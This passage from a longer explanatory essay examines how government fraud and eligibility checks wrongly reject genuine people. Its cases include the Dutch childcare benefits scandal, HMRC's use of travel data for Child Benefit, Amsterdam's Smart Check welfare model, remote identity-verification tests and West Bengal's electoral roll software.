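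An analyst could prevent part of this by training the program on fraud per check instead of total fraud. The recorded rate stays at 15% for casual workers and 5% for the others, so the program would settle at three checks to one instead of rising to nine to one. Three to one would still be wrong, because the labels are wrong. To correct them, someone would have to phone the people who gave up, 80 of them in the first year. Some impostors would lie, but even a rough count would show that many of the 80 were genuine.

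### Estimating errors from a biased sample

Large online platforms have a related problem, because their reviewers mostly look at accounts that have already been flagged. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta tried to estimate how common scams were on a messaging platform. Meta had more than a million accounts to assess and expert labels for about 42,000, which came from a review queue where flagged accounts were over-represented.

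The usual correction is *importance weighting*, in which each reviewed account counts for as many accounts as it represents. The weight for a given kind of account is

(its share of the whole platform) ÷ (its share of the reviewed accounts).

Suppose that suspicious-looking accounts make up 10% of a platform but half of the review queue. Each suspicious-looking account reviewed gets a weight of 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2, and each ordinary-looking one gets 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8. Reviewers look at 100 accounts, 50 of each kind. They find 40 scams among the suspicious-looking accounts, 36 of which a detection program had caught, and five among the ordinary-looking ones, one of which it had caught. Before weighting, the program's *sensitivity*, the share of scams it catches, appears to be 37 out of 45, or 82%. After weighting, the scams it caught add up to 9 (7.2 + 1.8) and all the scams found add up to 17 (8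 + 9), so its sensitivity is 53%. The estimated share of scams among all accounts also falls, from 45% to 17%.

Meta had three candidate measures of scams, one based on human review at a larger scale and two on language models. The human-review measure agreed strongly with the experts on the raw sample. After weighting, sensitivity fell sharply, to 17.3% for that measure and to 31.6% and 30.1% for the other two. The experts' labels implied that 31.9% of accounts were scams before weighting and 3.0% after. (Meta altered the published figures slightly to protect confidential data, but says that their relative sizes hold.) An error of that size can reverse a decision. With a cut-off of 10%, the threshold rule would justify rejecting an account picked at random if the base rate were 31.9%, but not if it were 3.0%.

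Darmon and colleagues call the 3.0% the best available estimate, not the truth. The labelled accounts were concentrated among a few kinds, so the weights varied widely and could not fully correct the sample. The team rejected all three measures. Weighting also assumes that reviewed and unreviewed accounts with the same features are alike. It would not help the invented agency, whose labels are themselves wrong, because giving a case a weight of 1.8 does not correct a record that lists a genuine user as an impostor.

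Delay is a further difficulty, because a card company learns that a payment was fraudulent only when the customer notices it, days or weeks later. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls this interval the blind period. During it, a company can watch only for indirect signs of trouble, such as a change in what the transactions look like. Solozobov altered some of the data in a set of about 590,000 transactions and tested this monitoring over simulated blind periods of 30 to 180 days. The monitoring detected every change in what the transactions looked like but, as theory predicts, detected nothing when they looked the same and only the relation between their appearance and fraud had changed.

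The changes were artificial, but real agencies could easily face the undetectable kind. Suppose the police arrest a fraud ring that used identities with few records, and honest newcomers with similar files start applying in its place. The agency's monitors would show nothing unusual, and it would keep refusing people with few records. A card company learns of its mistakes when customers read their statements, but an agency whose rejected applicants give up won't learn of its mistakes unless it asks them.

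### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, somebody could see many of the errors. From January 2005, the tax office paid part of families' childcare bills in advance, as a benefit to help parents combine work and family. IamExpat's *Over 4.000 childcare benefit scandal victims still await Dutch aid* reports that the tax office falsely accused 26,000 families of fraud between 2005 and 2019. Many lost their homes or jobs.

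The debts were so large because the tax office applied an all-or-nothing rule. If a parent could not prove that she had paid her full share, the office took back the whole year's benefit. Suppose a mother's childcare bill was €10,000, of which the benefit covered €9,000, and she could prove payment of only €9,800. She would have owed the full €9,000, whereas a proportional rule would have reduced her benefit by only 2%, or €180. The Council of State, the country's highest court for such cases, accepted this reading of the law until October 2019.

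Parents could also fail for reasons other than proof of payment. The Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2024), a set of written answers from a parliamentary inquiry, lists small errors that had led the tax office to reclaim everything, including a wrong date of birth, a wrong hourly rate and a missing signature, none of which shows that a child was not in childcare.

From 2013, the tax office also used a self-learning model that scored applications for risk, and staff examined those with the highest scores. One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. According to the Tweede Kamer answers, officials pursuing suspected fraud also recorded names, addresses and in some cases a second nationality outside the model, and shared this information freely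 within the tax office. It is hard to separate the model's share of the harm from the rule's. The model made some families more likely to be checked, but it was under the rule that a small mistake found in that check became a debt of thousands of euros.

The tax office also had a financial reason to keep looking for fraud. *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024), the House of Representatives' report of that inquiry, describes how budget cuts led agencies to rely on "business cases", in which a department justifies the cost of its inspectors by the money it expects them to recover. This gives the department a financial target for fraud. The committee found that this gave agencies an incentive to look for more fraud "even where none existed". The all-or-nothing rule would have made such a target much easier to meet. In the example above, it brings in fifty times as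 much as a proportional rule from the same €200 of missing receipts.

In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the tax office's treatment of several hundred families who had used one childminding agency, and recommended compensation. That year Sandra Palmen, then a lawyer at the tax office and now the state secretary in charge of compensating the victims, gave similar advice in an internal memo. She wrote that the office had acted wrongly towards these families and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and the memo became public only in 2020.

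Other warnings were weakened as they passed up through management. According to an earlier parliamentary committee quoted in the Tweede Kamer answers, staff who dealt with the public would judge a measure unworkable, and each layer of management would then rate it a little more workable than the layer below had. An agency might tell a ministry that it could carry out a law if certain conditions were met, and the conditions would then be left out. UWV, the agency that pays Dutch unemployment and disability benefits, warned that a new law on fines required it to judge how far a person was to blame but gave no criteria. The government ignored the warning. From January 2013 until a court intervened in November 2014, the standard fine was 100% of the overpayment.

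Parliament held two inquiries. In December 2020, the first inquiry's report, *Unprecedented injustice*, established what had happened, and the cabinet resigned the next month. The second inquiry, which reported in February 2024, examined how it could have happened. It blamed all three branches of government: parliament for passing bad laws and failing to fix them, the agencies for acting unlawfully, and the administrative courts for ignoring devastating effects they knew about. It also blamed MPs and journalists for pushing each other towards tougher policy.

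The second committee did not have all the evidence. Welingelichte Kringen's *Kabinet heeft spijt van niet eerder delen terugvinden 'datakluis'* reports that the tax office later found a store of tens of millions of documents that it should have handed over. An employee knew about the store in 2022, while the committee was still collecting material. The cabinet has apologised for telling parliament late but denies that anyone meant to hide the documents.

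### Compensation and the opposite error

About 69,000 people applied for compensation, and by March 2026 the government had recognised more than 43,000 of them as victims, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026), a notice on the Dutch government's website. These victims had received an average of more than €40,000. Around 19,000 had asked for more, for instance because they had lost a house or a job, and 3,300 had received it. Another notice, Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026), lists a minimum payment of €30,000 and about 7,400 parents contesting their assessment.

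Progress since then has been slow. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reported that the foundation handling most of the additional claims was settling about 300 a month in September. The foundation would need to settle at least 675 a month to make every entitled parent an offer by the end of 2027. *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (Enneking, 2026) describes a bill from October that would set clearer steps and deadlines.

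In a case brought by one victim's children, a court in The Hague held the state liable on 25 November 2026 for harm done to them. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) raised the ruling in parliament eight days later, in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*. The ruling may not help many others. According to *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*, on the opinion site De Dagelijkse Standaard, the judges treated the family as exceptional because the tax office had pursued the mother over eight benefit years.

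The government needed its own eligibility check to decide which victims to compensate. The criterion was unfair treatment by the state, and one proxy for this was that the tax office had stopped a parent's benefit without first sending her a letter. Ministers assumed that the archive of letters was incomplete and chose to believe parents who said they had received nothing.

NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC. Seven people close to the operation told NRC that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 compensated parents had not been victims. At the minimum payment, their compensation would come to €600 million. Government auditors have since found the archive of letters accurate. The finance ministry did not expressly deny NRC's figure, but said that nobody could draw a sound conclusion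 without reassessing every file. According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), the ministry doesn't intend to work out how much it paid wrongly or to reclaim any of it.

NRC's figure is uncertain because it comes from unnamed sources and internal documents. At least one court case fits the pattern. *Gezin dat helemaal geen slachtoffer toeslagenschandaal was kreeg toch 7 ton*, published by Welingelichte Kringen, describes a family that had received more than €690,000 before a court ruled on their case. The court found that the tax office had repeatedly written to the mother for proof and had been entitled to reclaim the benefit. The family's lawyer disputes the court's reasoning and expects to appeal.

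NRC's sources said that officials had warned about the letters from the start, and that politicians and senior officials ignored the warnings for fear of being accused again of treating citizens unfairly. If that is true, the Dutch state tolerated false rejections in one decade and false acceptances in the next. A habit of preferring whichever mistake causes less trouble at the time can explain both, while a wish to exclude people cannot. Such a habit also gives some reason to expect that an agency will tolerate fewer false rejections once they become a scandal.

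### Neglect or intent

Defenders of the agencies point out that official inquiries usually find hurried legislation, weak supervision and too few staff, and rarely a plan to turn genuine users away. The second Dutch committee, for example, wrote mostly about blindness, budget cuts and bad drafting. Even in the Robodebt case, the corrupt conduct was misleading people about the scheme, not setting it up to harm honest claimants. If neglect causes the errors, more staff and better audits should help, but an agency that wanted the errors would find ways around both.

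The defenders also have a public-interest argument. When parliament discussed the inquiry's recommendations, the PVV member Edgar Mulder said he did not want to "bake leniency" into legislation, because "real fraudsters simply need to be tackled" (NL Times, *PVV doesn't want to "bake leniency into" fraud approach*). The compensation scheme gives this argument some force. According to Hart van Nederland, the wrongly recognised parents cost money, and processing their cases also delayed help for the real victims.

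This reply works well against the claim that agencies want their errors, but less well against the claim that they tolerate them. Understaffing is usually somebody's decision. A minister who cuts complaints staff while knowing that the complaints are continuing has tolerated the errors, even if she regrets them. The lack of a motive in an inquiry's report is informative only if the inquiry looked for one. When asked whether officials had used nationality deliberately, the second Dutch committee answered that it had not investigated their intentions and could not say.

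There is good evidence that the errors went unseen in the early years and by people at the top. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024) paraphrases the committee as saying that the hunt for fraud went on for years "largely unnoticed". Warnings were softened at each level of management, which helps explain how ministers could miss problems that clerks knew about. But the tax office had the Ombudsman's report and Palmen's memo by 2017, and judges were hearing individual families' cases. From 2017 at the latest, the better explanation is that institutions tolerated the errors, and this is the best supported of the three claims overall.

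Whether anyone wanted the errors depends on what counts as an error. The business cases are evidence that agencies wanted to recover more money, and the use of nationality is evidence that the tax office was readier to suspect foreigners. Neither proves that officials set out to take benefits from people they believed were entitled to them. The all-or-nothing rule comes closest to proving this, because an official who reclaimed €9,000 over a missing signature could often see that the child had been in childcare. But she may have thought that the law left her no choice. A record of a senior official rejecting proportional recovery because it would bring in less money would be much stronger evidence. The tens of millions of documents that the committee never received would be a sensible place to look for one.

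## Do better data and better models remove the errors?

An agency usually tries better data or a better model first to correct its errors. People who hold the threshold view expect steady gains from this, but measurement researchers expect gains only when the agency changes what it measures. For example, a sharper photograph of Thalía Sánchez's car would still have shown only where the car was.

Several public bodies have revised a check, or compared competing versions of one, and published what happened to genuine users. Their results can help answer this question.

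### Airline records and Child Benefit

Child Benefit goes to about 6.9 million families in the UK. In 2026–27 it is worth £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each further child. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays it to people who are responsible for a child and, with some exceptions, live in the UK. After the first claim, HMRC may hear nothing from a family until the child turns 16, so a parent who emigrates without telling HMRC can keep receiving the money for years.

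In 2021 HMRC saw a way to find these parents using the Home Office's international travel records. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by Parliament's spending watchdog, explains the limits of those records. Carriers send passengers' details to the Home Office before a journey, so the records include people who then cancelled or missed their flight. The UK does not collect border-control data on people leaving, and its data on people arriving were not on the systems the Home Office uses to share data. At first HMRC used only flight records, so a mother who flew to Spain and came home by ferry would appear never to have returned. The Home Office warned HMRC that the records alone could not establish residence.

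In a 2024 pilot, HMRC sent the Home Office details of a random sample of 200,000 claimants and got back 4,262 who seemed to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks. Staff dropped 79 of these for reasons such as death. Experienced compliance officers then checked the rest against the payroll records that employers file for income tax, and dropped another 527 who still seemed to have a job in the UK. HMRC stopped payments to the remaining 3,656 and asked them to prove they lived in the country. It eventually found 2,245 of them, or 61%, ineligible.

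By HMRC's usual standards this was a success, since about half of its other Child Benefit enquiries find fraud or error. But HMRC also stopped payments to 1,411 eligible people. It had predicted that its enquiries would reach eligible claimants in less than 1% of cases, and the pilot result was consistent with that, since 1,411 is 0.7% of 200,000. Applying the same test to all 6.9 million families would catch roughly 77,000 ineligible claimants and stop payments to about 49,000 eligible ones.

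### The rollout of August 2025

HMRC had planned to use experienced staff for the full rollout too, but they were not available in time, so it hired temporary staff. Reading payroll records takes some judgement, because a person may be drawing a pension, working for a foreign employer or running her own company. HMRC thought this work too complicated for new staff, so at a workshop in May 2025 operational staff moved the payroll check from the start of the process to the end, after HMRC would already have stopped the payments.

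The search window also grew from the previous 12 months to the previous five years. HMRC had not planned this and noticed only after the rollout had begun, because the proportion of claimants that the Home Office matched looked much the same as before. With the longer window, a long stay abroad in 2021 could count against a parent who had been home ever since. HMRC questioned some parents about children born after the supposed absence.

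By October, HMRC had opened enquiries into 23,794 claimants and suspended their payments. The National Audit Office compares the results with those of the pilot, measuring both as a share of all the matches HMRC investigated.

| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Found eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
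| Cleared by the payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Unresolved in April 2026 | 0 | 628 (3%) |
| Payments suspended | 3,656 | 23,794 |

The National Audit Office announced with the report that HMRC had suspended payments to over 8,000 eligible claimants without warning. That figure seems to include only the 8,829 whom HMRC found eligible after an enquiry. Adding the people whom the payroll check later cleared brings the total to 14,156, or 59% of everyone suspended. A few of those may have lived abroad but had a British employer, so the number of eligible claimants is probably a little lower.

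Moving the payroll check could not by itself have caused the fall from 54% to 38%, because both percentages include the people whom that check cleared. But the move meant that HMRC stopped payments to 5,327 people, most of whom the pilot's procedure would not have affected.

So the fall needs another explanation. The National Audit Office warns that the two stages are hard to compare. HMRC attributes the fall to its decision in late October to let claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. It also says the payroll check it brought back that month was simpler than the pilot's and erred in claimants' favour.

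The lenient payroll check cannot account for the whole fall. If it had cleared the same share of people as in the pilot, about 2,300 more would have faced a full enquiry. Even if HMRC had found every one of them ineligible, along with all 628 unresolved cases, the ineligible share would have reached only 50%. The rest of the fall presumably comes from impostors who passed as genuine on the telephone, or from worse matches, such as those the five-year window added. HMRC could find out how much each contributed by checking a sample of the people who confirmed by telephone.

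Northern Ireland shows most clearly how the travel records could fail. A family that flies from Belfast to Spain, returns through Dublin and drives home across the open land border leaves a record of its departure but not of its return. About 800 of the claimants in the rollout, or roughly 3%, lived in Northern Ireland, so this route can explain only a small part of the total.

Even a perfect record of border crossings would show only where a parent had been, not whether they were entitled to Child Benefit. A government employee posted overseas may still be entitled, and so may some people who have moved to countries covered by Britain's withdrawal agreement with the European Union. HMRC tried to deal with the European cases by asking everyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area to fill in a 73-question form, compared with 14 questions in the pilot. Most claimants in the rollout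 probably received the longer form.

HMRC puts the gross savings from the first rollout at £60 million. It had assumed £128 million for the first year but completed fewer enquiries than planned. The £60 million is about £6,300 for each of the roughly 9,500 ineligible claims HMRC expects to confirm. A family with one child would take four and a half years to receive that much, so the estimate presumably includes payments HMRC would otherwise have made well into the future.

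### What HMRC changed in March 2026

HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October 2025 and restarted in March 2026 with 50 a week, rising to 100 in the second half of April. It again checks payroll records first. The Home Office now also matches ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys, and HMRC excludes Northern Irish claimants who travelled to Ireland and children born after the absence. HMRC now asks for two kinds of evidence instead of four and gives claimants a month to reply before it stops any payments.

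Ferry and tunnel records improve the original proxy because they let the Home Office see more people coming back. Payroll records are a different proxy, since they can show that a parent is working in the UK whatever the airlines recorded. The month's notice means that an error in the data no longer cuts off a family's income immediately, though it does not make either proxy more accurate.

The notice is also cheap. Four weeks' benefit for one child is about £108. If HMRC had given four weeks' notice to everyone in the first rollout, it would have paid the 9,010 ineligible claimants a little under £1 million more, or about £1.6 million if each had two children. HMRC defended immediate suspension by pointing out that 61% of enquiries in the pilot found someone ineligible. But the threshold rule should compare the harm of stopping a genuine family's money with the cost of paying an ineligible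 one for another month, not with the years of payments that HMRC would save with or without notice.

The payroll check also has gaps, since it does not cover the self-employed or parents who stay at home with small children and so have no payroll record. HMRC has been looking at border entry data, self-employed people's tax returns, other benefit records and credit files. According to the National Audit Office, most of this work is exploratory, and HMRC has not yet found another source that reliably improves the test of residence. That fits what measurement researchers would predict, but it may only mean that the work is at an early stage.

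### Amsterdam's Smart Check

HMRC used a simple matching rule. The city of Amsterdam, which took more care over fairness than most governments do, tried Smart Check, a model that learned from past cases to select welfare applications for investigation. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find problems with a larger share of those it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the code and designed tests that the city ran on its own case data, because European law prevented the city from sharing individual records.

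Smart Check scored each application on 15 features. These did not include gender or ethnic background, though the designers knew that some of the features might be correlated with them. The designers chose an *explainable boosting machine*, a type of model that lets staff see how much each feature adds to the score. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements, call the applicant in or make a home visit.

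The designers trained the model on past investigations, which staff had labelled "investigation-worthy" or not. The city admitted that these labels were open to subjective interpretation, so the model partly learned to imitate caseworkers' suspicions. More than half the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas in normal work staff flagged only about 7% of people on welfare.

A gap that large changes what a score means. Suppose that half the training cases were faulty, that the scores were accurate for the training cases, and that 7% of real applications are faulty. A score of 0.56 then means odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or 1.27 to 1, among the training cases. Real applications start at odds of 7 to 93 instead of 1 to 1, so multiplying 1.27 by 7/93 gives odds of about 0.096 to 1, or a 9% chance. To investigate only people with a true 56% chance of a faulty application, the city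 would have to raise the threshold to about 0.94. This is a rough estimate of how far off the threshold could be, because the 7% counts flags rather than confirmed faults.

Before putting Smart Check into use, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and asked staff to reinvestigate the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. Caseworkers had different biases. They wrongly investigated women more often than men, and people without Dutch nationality apparently less often than Dutch people.

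Whether a model treats two groups equally depends on which errors an analyst counts. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 35% | 53% |
| Share of all applicants flagged wrongly | 14% | 18% |
| Share flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 26% | 44% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |

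By the first three measures the model was harder on non-Dutch applicants, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants flagged wrongly, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. A model that makes mistakes generally can't equalise every measure at once if one group's applications need investigating more often. But a more accurate model would make fewer mistakes about both groups and could narrow several gaps together, so Lighthouse Reports seems to go too far when it states that reducing the gap on one measure will always increase it on another. That may hold when a designer only redistributes the same mistakes.

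Amsterdam redistributed the errors by *reweighting* the training data. Suppose the data contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of them labelled worthy of investigation, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them labelled that way. The designer counts each Western case labelled worthy of investigation 1.25 times and each such non-Western case 0.83 times. For the remaining cases, the weights are 0.83 for Western applicants and 1.25 for non-Western applicants. Half of each group's weighted cases are now labelled worthy of investigation, so the model is less likely to learn to associate nationality, or anything correlated with it, with a faulty application. Reweighting removed most of the gap by nationality on the city's test cases. It also widened the gap between full-time parents and other people, which nobody had tried to correct.

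In the Dutch government's public register of algorithms, the City of Amsterdam claimed that its Smart Check model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost every sensitive characteristic and was better than staff at choosing what to investigate. From June to August 2023, the city used the model on all incoming applications. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, the opposite of the original bias. Investigations increased, but investigators were hardly more likely to find a problem than under the old process. In late November, the city announced that it was shelving the project.

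Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of people investigated, but the low threshold doesn't explain why the bias changed direction. The 2023 applicants may have differed from earlier ones, investigators may have judged them differently, and some of the change could be chance, since the pilot lasted only three months. The reweighting had corrected a pattern in one set of old cases, and the city had no particular reason to expect the same pattern in new ones.

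### Selfies and identity cards

Steady improvement looks more likely when the proxy is a face. Checking whether an applicant's face matches the photograph on a genuine identity card is very close to checking whether she is the card's owner, which is what an agency wants to know. A flight record is a much less direct measure of where a family lives.

FedScoop's *GSA tests find facial matching tech has 'disproportionately high' false rejection rates* describes early tests in which the technology wrongly rejected African Americans disproportionately often. GSA, which runs Login.gov, published these findings in its plan for fairer digital services and later paid for a much larger study. Between August 2023 and April 2024, 3,991 people across the United States used their own phones to photograph their identity cards and faces for each of five commercial products, in random order. *A large-scale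 study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports how often each product rejected these genuine people, whatever the cause. It gives the products animal names to keep the vendors anonymous.

| Product | Genuine users rejected | Range treated as equal | Groups reported outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 6.0–15.0% | None |
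| Badger | 14.3% | 6.4–22.2% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 9.7–19.5% | Asian American and Pacific Islander (lower) |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 10.3–21.3% | Black; darkest skin tones (higher) |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 44.9–61.3% | None |

To set the range for each product, the researchers drew 1,000 random samples from their participants, allowing repeats, and recorded the largest change in any group's rejection rate in each sample. A group's rejection rate was unlikely to fall outside the resulting range by chance. Dingo therefore rejected more than 21.3% of Black participants and more than 21.3% of people with the darkest skin tones.

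An agency using Dingo could remove much of that difference by switching to Marmot, and would turn away fewer people overall. People who hold the threshold view have this kind of improvement in mind. But a product inside its range may still treat groups differently. Badger could have rejected 22% of one group, 1.5 times its average, without counting as unequal. The ranges were wider because only 576 participants had the darkest skin tones, and three other products came close to their upper limits for that group. Hedgehog kept every group within its range while rejecting more than half of all genuine users.

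These rejection rates do not show which product an agency should buy, because Fatima and colleagues did not report how many fraudulent applications each product accepted. Marmot might have rejected fewer genuine people because it was less strict. In Biometric Update's *GSA biometrics evaluation raises scope and purpose questions ahead of pilot*, an executive at FaceTec, a rival vendor, objects that GSA tested companies that assemble identity checks instead of companies that specialise in biometrics. His firm has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, better products may have existed at the time.

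Participants did not learn whether they had passed, so they had no reason to try again as a real applicant might. Repeated failures are unlikely to be independent, since a scratched card will still be scratched on the third attempt. Three attempts with Marmot would therefore probably leave more genuine users rejected than the roughly one in 900 expected if failures were independent. The published rates are for each product separately, so they do not show how many of the 3,991 people failed with all five. A better choice of vendor would not have helped those people.

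More recent tests suggest that these systems have more trouble checking an identity document than matching a selfie to the photograph on it. In 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security tested parts of these systems separately. Ten of 16 systems met every minimum standard for matching the selfie, and five met the stricter goals, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. For document checks, Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that only one of seven systems met the target for rejecting fraudulent documents, and a different one met the target for accepting genuine documents. Incode's system rejected just 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.79% of fraudulent ones, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document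 validation among RIVR winners*.

Another step, the *liveness check*, tests whether the camera is seeing a living person or a copy such as a printed photograph or a mask. In Biometric Update's *Aware reveals double results in RIVR’s biometric PAD track*, the share of genuine people treated as fakes ranges from under 0.5% to 6%, depending on the system. If the card check, the liveness check and the face match each independently rejected 4% of genuine users, together they would reject 11.5%, slightly more than Marmot did. Even with perfect face matching, the other two checks would still reject about 8%.

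### A face check that assumes sight

Some people never get as far as the face match. In *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, Oommen and Sharma (2026) studied how blind and low-vision Americans prove their identity to government services. They analysed 219 Reddit posts and interviewed 16 people, 11 of them totally blind.

One participant compared two face checks. Apple's Face ID uses sounds and vibrations to help users position their faces, and he could use it alone. ID.me, a company that verifies identities for government agencies, guided him with visual cues on the screen, and he needed a sighted helper. More accurate matching by ID.me would not help someone in his position, because the software compares faces only after it receives a usable picture.

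Photographing a card is hard for the same reason. The participant who preferred Face ID steadied his phone at elbow height, took the picture, and ran it through text-recognition software to check whether he had photographed the right side. Another lost access to a Social Security account because the system rejected every upload and gave no explanation that a screen reader could read aloud.

Oommen and Sharma compare two face checks, Face ID and a government service's, and only the government check excluded the user. This suggests that the fault lies in how the software guides the user. Oommen and Sharma draw a broader conclusion, calling the problem a structural property of visual biometric checks. A designer could fix the guidance without making the matching more accurate. But Face ID only recognises a face the phone already knows, so a government service that copied its guidance would still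 need an accessible way to capture the card.

Sixteen interviews can't show how common these failures are, and many of the Reddit posts describe problems that sighted people have too. The GSA study doesn't show it either, because Fatima and colleagues excluded everyone who gave up before finishing all five products. They would have excluded a blind person who couldn't take the first photograph, which would make the rejection rates look lower.

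One interviewee had proved her identity to a company by video call. A trained agent could tell her how to hold her documents, and the call worked well, but Social Security offered nothing similar. Several participants relied on the telephone and worried that criminals could now imitate a voice. Impostors can also exploit alternative ways of proving identity, so an agency has to test these for false acceptances like any other check.

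### Which errors better data removed

The Child Benefit figures give a rough count of the errors that more data can remove. In the pilot, 1,938 of the people investigated were eligible or had a British payroll record. Payroll data cleared 527 of them (27%), and the other 73% had to prove their case themselves. In the first rollout, a more lenient payroll check cleared 5,327 of 14,156 (38%), and the other 62% needed documents or a telephone call. Ferry and tunnel records will probably clear some of the rest now, but nobody has published how many.

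The payroll check worked because it brought in a different kind of evidence. The five-year window gave HMRC more of the same travel data, and probably made matters worse. This supports the measurement researchers' view when the proxy is poor. The threshold view fits face matching better, because the proxy was already good and an agency can reject fewer genuine people by buying a better product. A self-employed father who drove home from Dublin and a blind woman who can't line up her card need some other way to prove their case, because neither more travel data nor a better face matcher helps them.

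### Testing on people already known to be genuine

HMRC learned how often its test was wrong by stopping people's money and waiting for them to object. It could have learned much of this beforehand by running the test on people it already knew to be resident. The Homeland Security matching test worked this way. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that 1,632 volunteers took part, using three models of phone. They came to a test centre in Maryland, where a false rejection did them no harm.

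Suppose HMRC had tested its Child Benefit check by recruiting 2,000 families whose children's teachers could confirm that they lived in the UK. It would have sent their names to the Home Office along with everyone else's, without writing letters or stopping payments. If the check had flagged 1% of them as apparently abroad, as in the pilot, that would be 20 families. With a 95% margin of error, the true rate would be between about 0.6% and 1.4%, or between 39,000 and 99,000 families nationally. This estimate is imprecise, but it would have alerted HMRC to the problem before any letters went out.

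A sample of 2,000 would contain very few people from any small group. HMRC would therefore have to recruit extra families in Northern Ireland, self-employed parents and people who often travel by ferry, and report their results separately.

It would also need a careful way to establish that the families were genuine. People with good records are the easiest to recruit and the least likely to fail. If HMRC had picked families with a British employer, its payroll check would have cleared almost all of them and looked excellent. The proof of residence has to come from a source the check does not use, such as a school or a home visit. Anyone who gives up partway should count as a rejection, since a real claimant who gives up gets no benefit.

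The trial also needs known impostors, or an agency could get a perfect result by accepting everybody. GSA mixed known fraudulent applications into its study to stop vendors from making their products more lenient, but Fatima and colleagues left those applications out of the published results. Volunteers acting as impostors won't try as hard as a fraud ring, so false acceptances would probably be more common in practice.

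The agency could then improve its data or model and rerun the test on the same people. If most of those it had wrongly rejected now passed, and the impostors still failed, the threshold view would be right about that test. If the same people kept failing after each improvement, the agency would know before launch who needed another way to prove their case, and could ask them what evidence they have.

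## Do notices, human review and appeals find the errors?

Agencies often answer criticism of a faulty check by saying that the software only flags cases, and that a person then reviews each one, notifies whoever it concerns and hears any objection. If this process works, an agency can use a fairly poor proxy without doing much harm, because someone will catch the mistakes before they matter. India's Election Commission gave this answer about its revision of the electoral roll in West Bengal, where the software flagged more than 13 million people.

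### The rules in West Bengal

In October 2025 the Commission announced a Special Intensive Revision, in which every voter has to register again, for West Bengal and 11 other states and territories. It wanted a roll of people entitled to vote, who must be adult citizens living in the constituency. Its main proxy for eligibility was a link to the roll from the last such exercise, in 2002. A voter who could show that she or a relative was on the old roll did not have to produce documents. About 3.2 million people in West Bengal had no such link, and officials began summoning them to prove their citizenship.

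Up to this point the Commission had worked much like some school districts, which clear most families by database and ask the rest for papers. But weeks before the draft roll was due, it switched on software that looked for "logical discrepancies" among voters who did have a link. The Reporters' Collective, a group of investigative journalists, published the software's rules, each of which can flag a genuine voter.

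| The software flags a voter if | A genuine voter it would flag |
|---|---|
| More than six voters name the same ancestor | Any of the nine children and adult grandchildren of one woman |
| A parent is less than 15 or more than 45 years older | A man whose father was 46 when he was born |
| A grandparent is less than 40 years older | A woman whose mother and grandmother both gave birth at 19 |
| The relative's name differs from the old roll | A man whose father is "Md" on his form and "Mohammed" on the roll |
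| The voter's gender doesn't fit the name | A woman with a name that men also use |

Reports differ on the exact limits. *Still to decide legality of logical discrepancy* (Ananthakrishnan, 2026) cites records from state election offices that put the upper limit for a parent at 50 years.

The grandparent rule conflicts with the parent rule. The woman in the third row is 19 years younger than her mother, who is 19 years younger than the grandmother, so both age gaps pass the parent test. But the grandmother is only 38 years older than her granddaughter, so the software raises a flag if the granddaughter cites her. The Commission could have found this specification failure by comparing the two rules on paper, before it checked any voters.

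Other flags came from the way the Commission digitised the old roll. The paper lists were mostly in Bengali, and the Commission's software converted the names to English letters before comparing them. Members of the Oraon community often spell a common surname "Xalxo", but the software produced "Khalkho" from the Bengali script and reported a mismatch. A senior state official told The Reporters' Collective that nobody knew whether the digitisation was 95% accurate or 60%. At 95%, if that means one entry in 20 was wrong, misreadings alone could have flagged nearly 4 million of the state's roughly 76 million voters.

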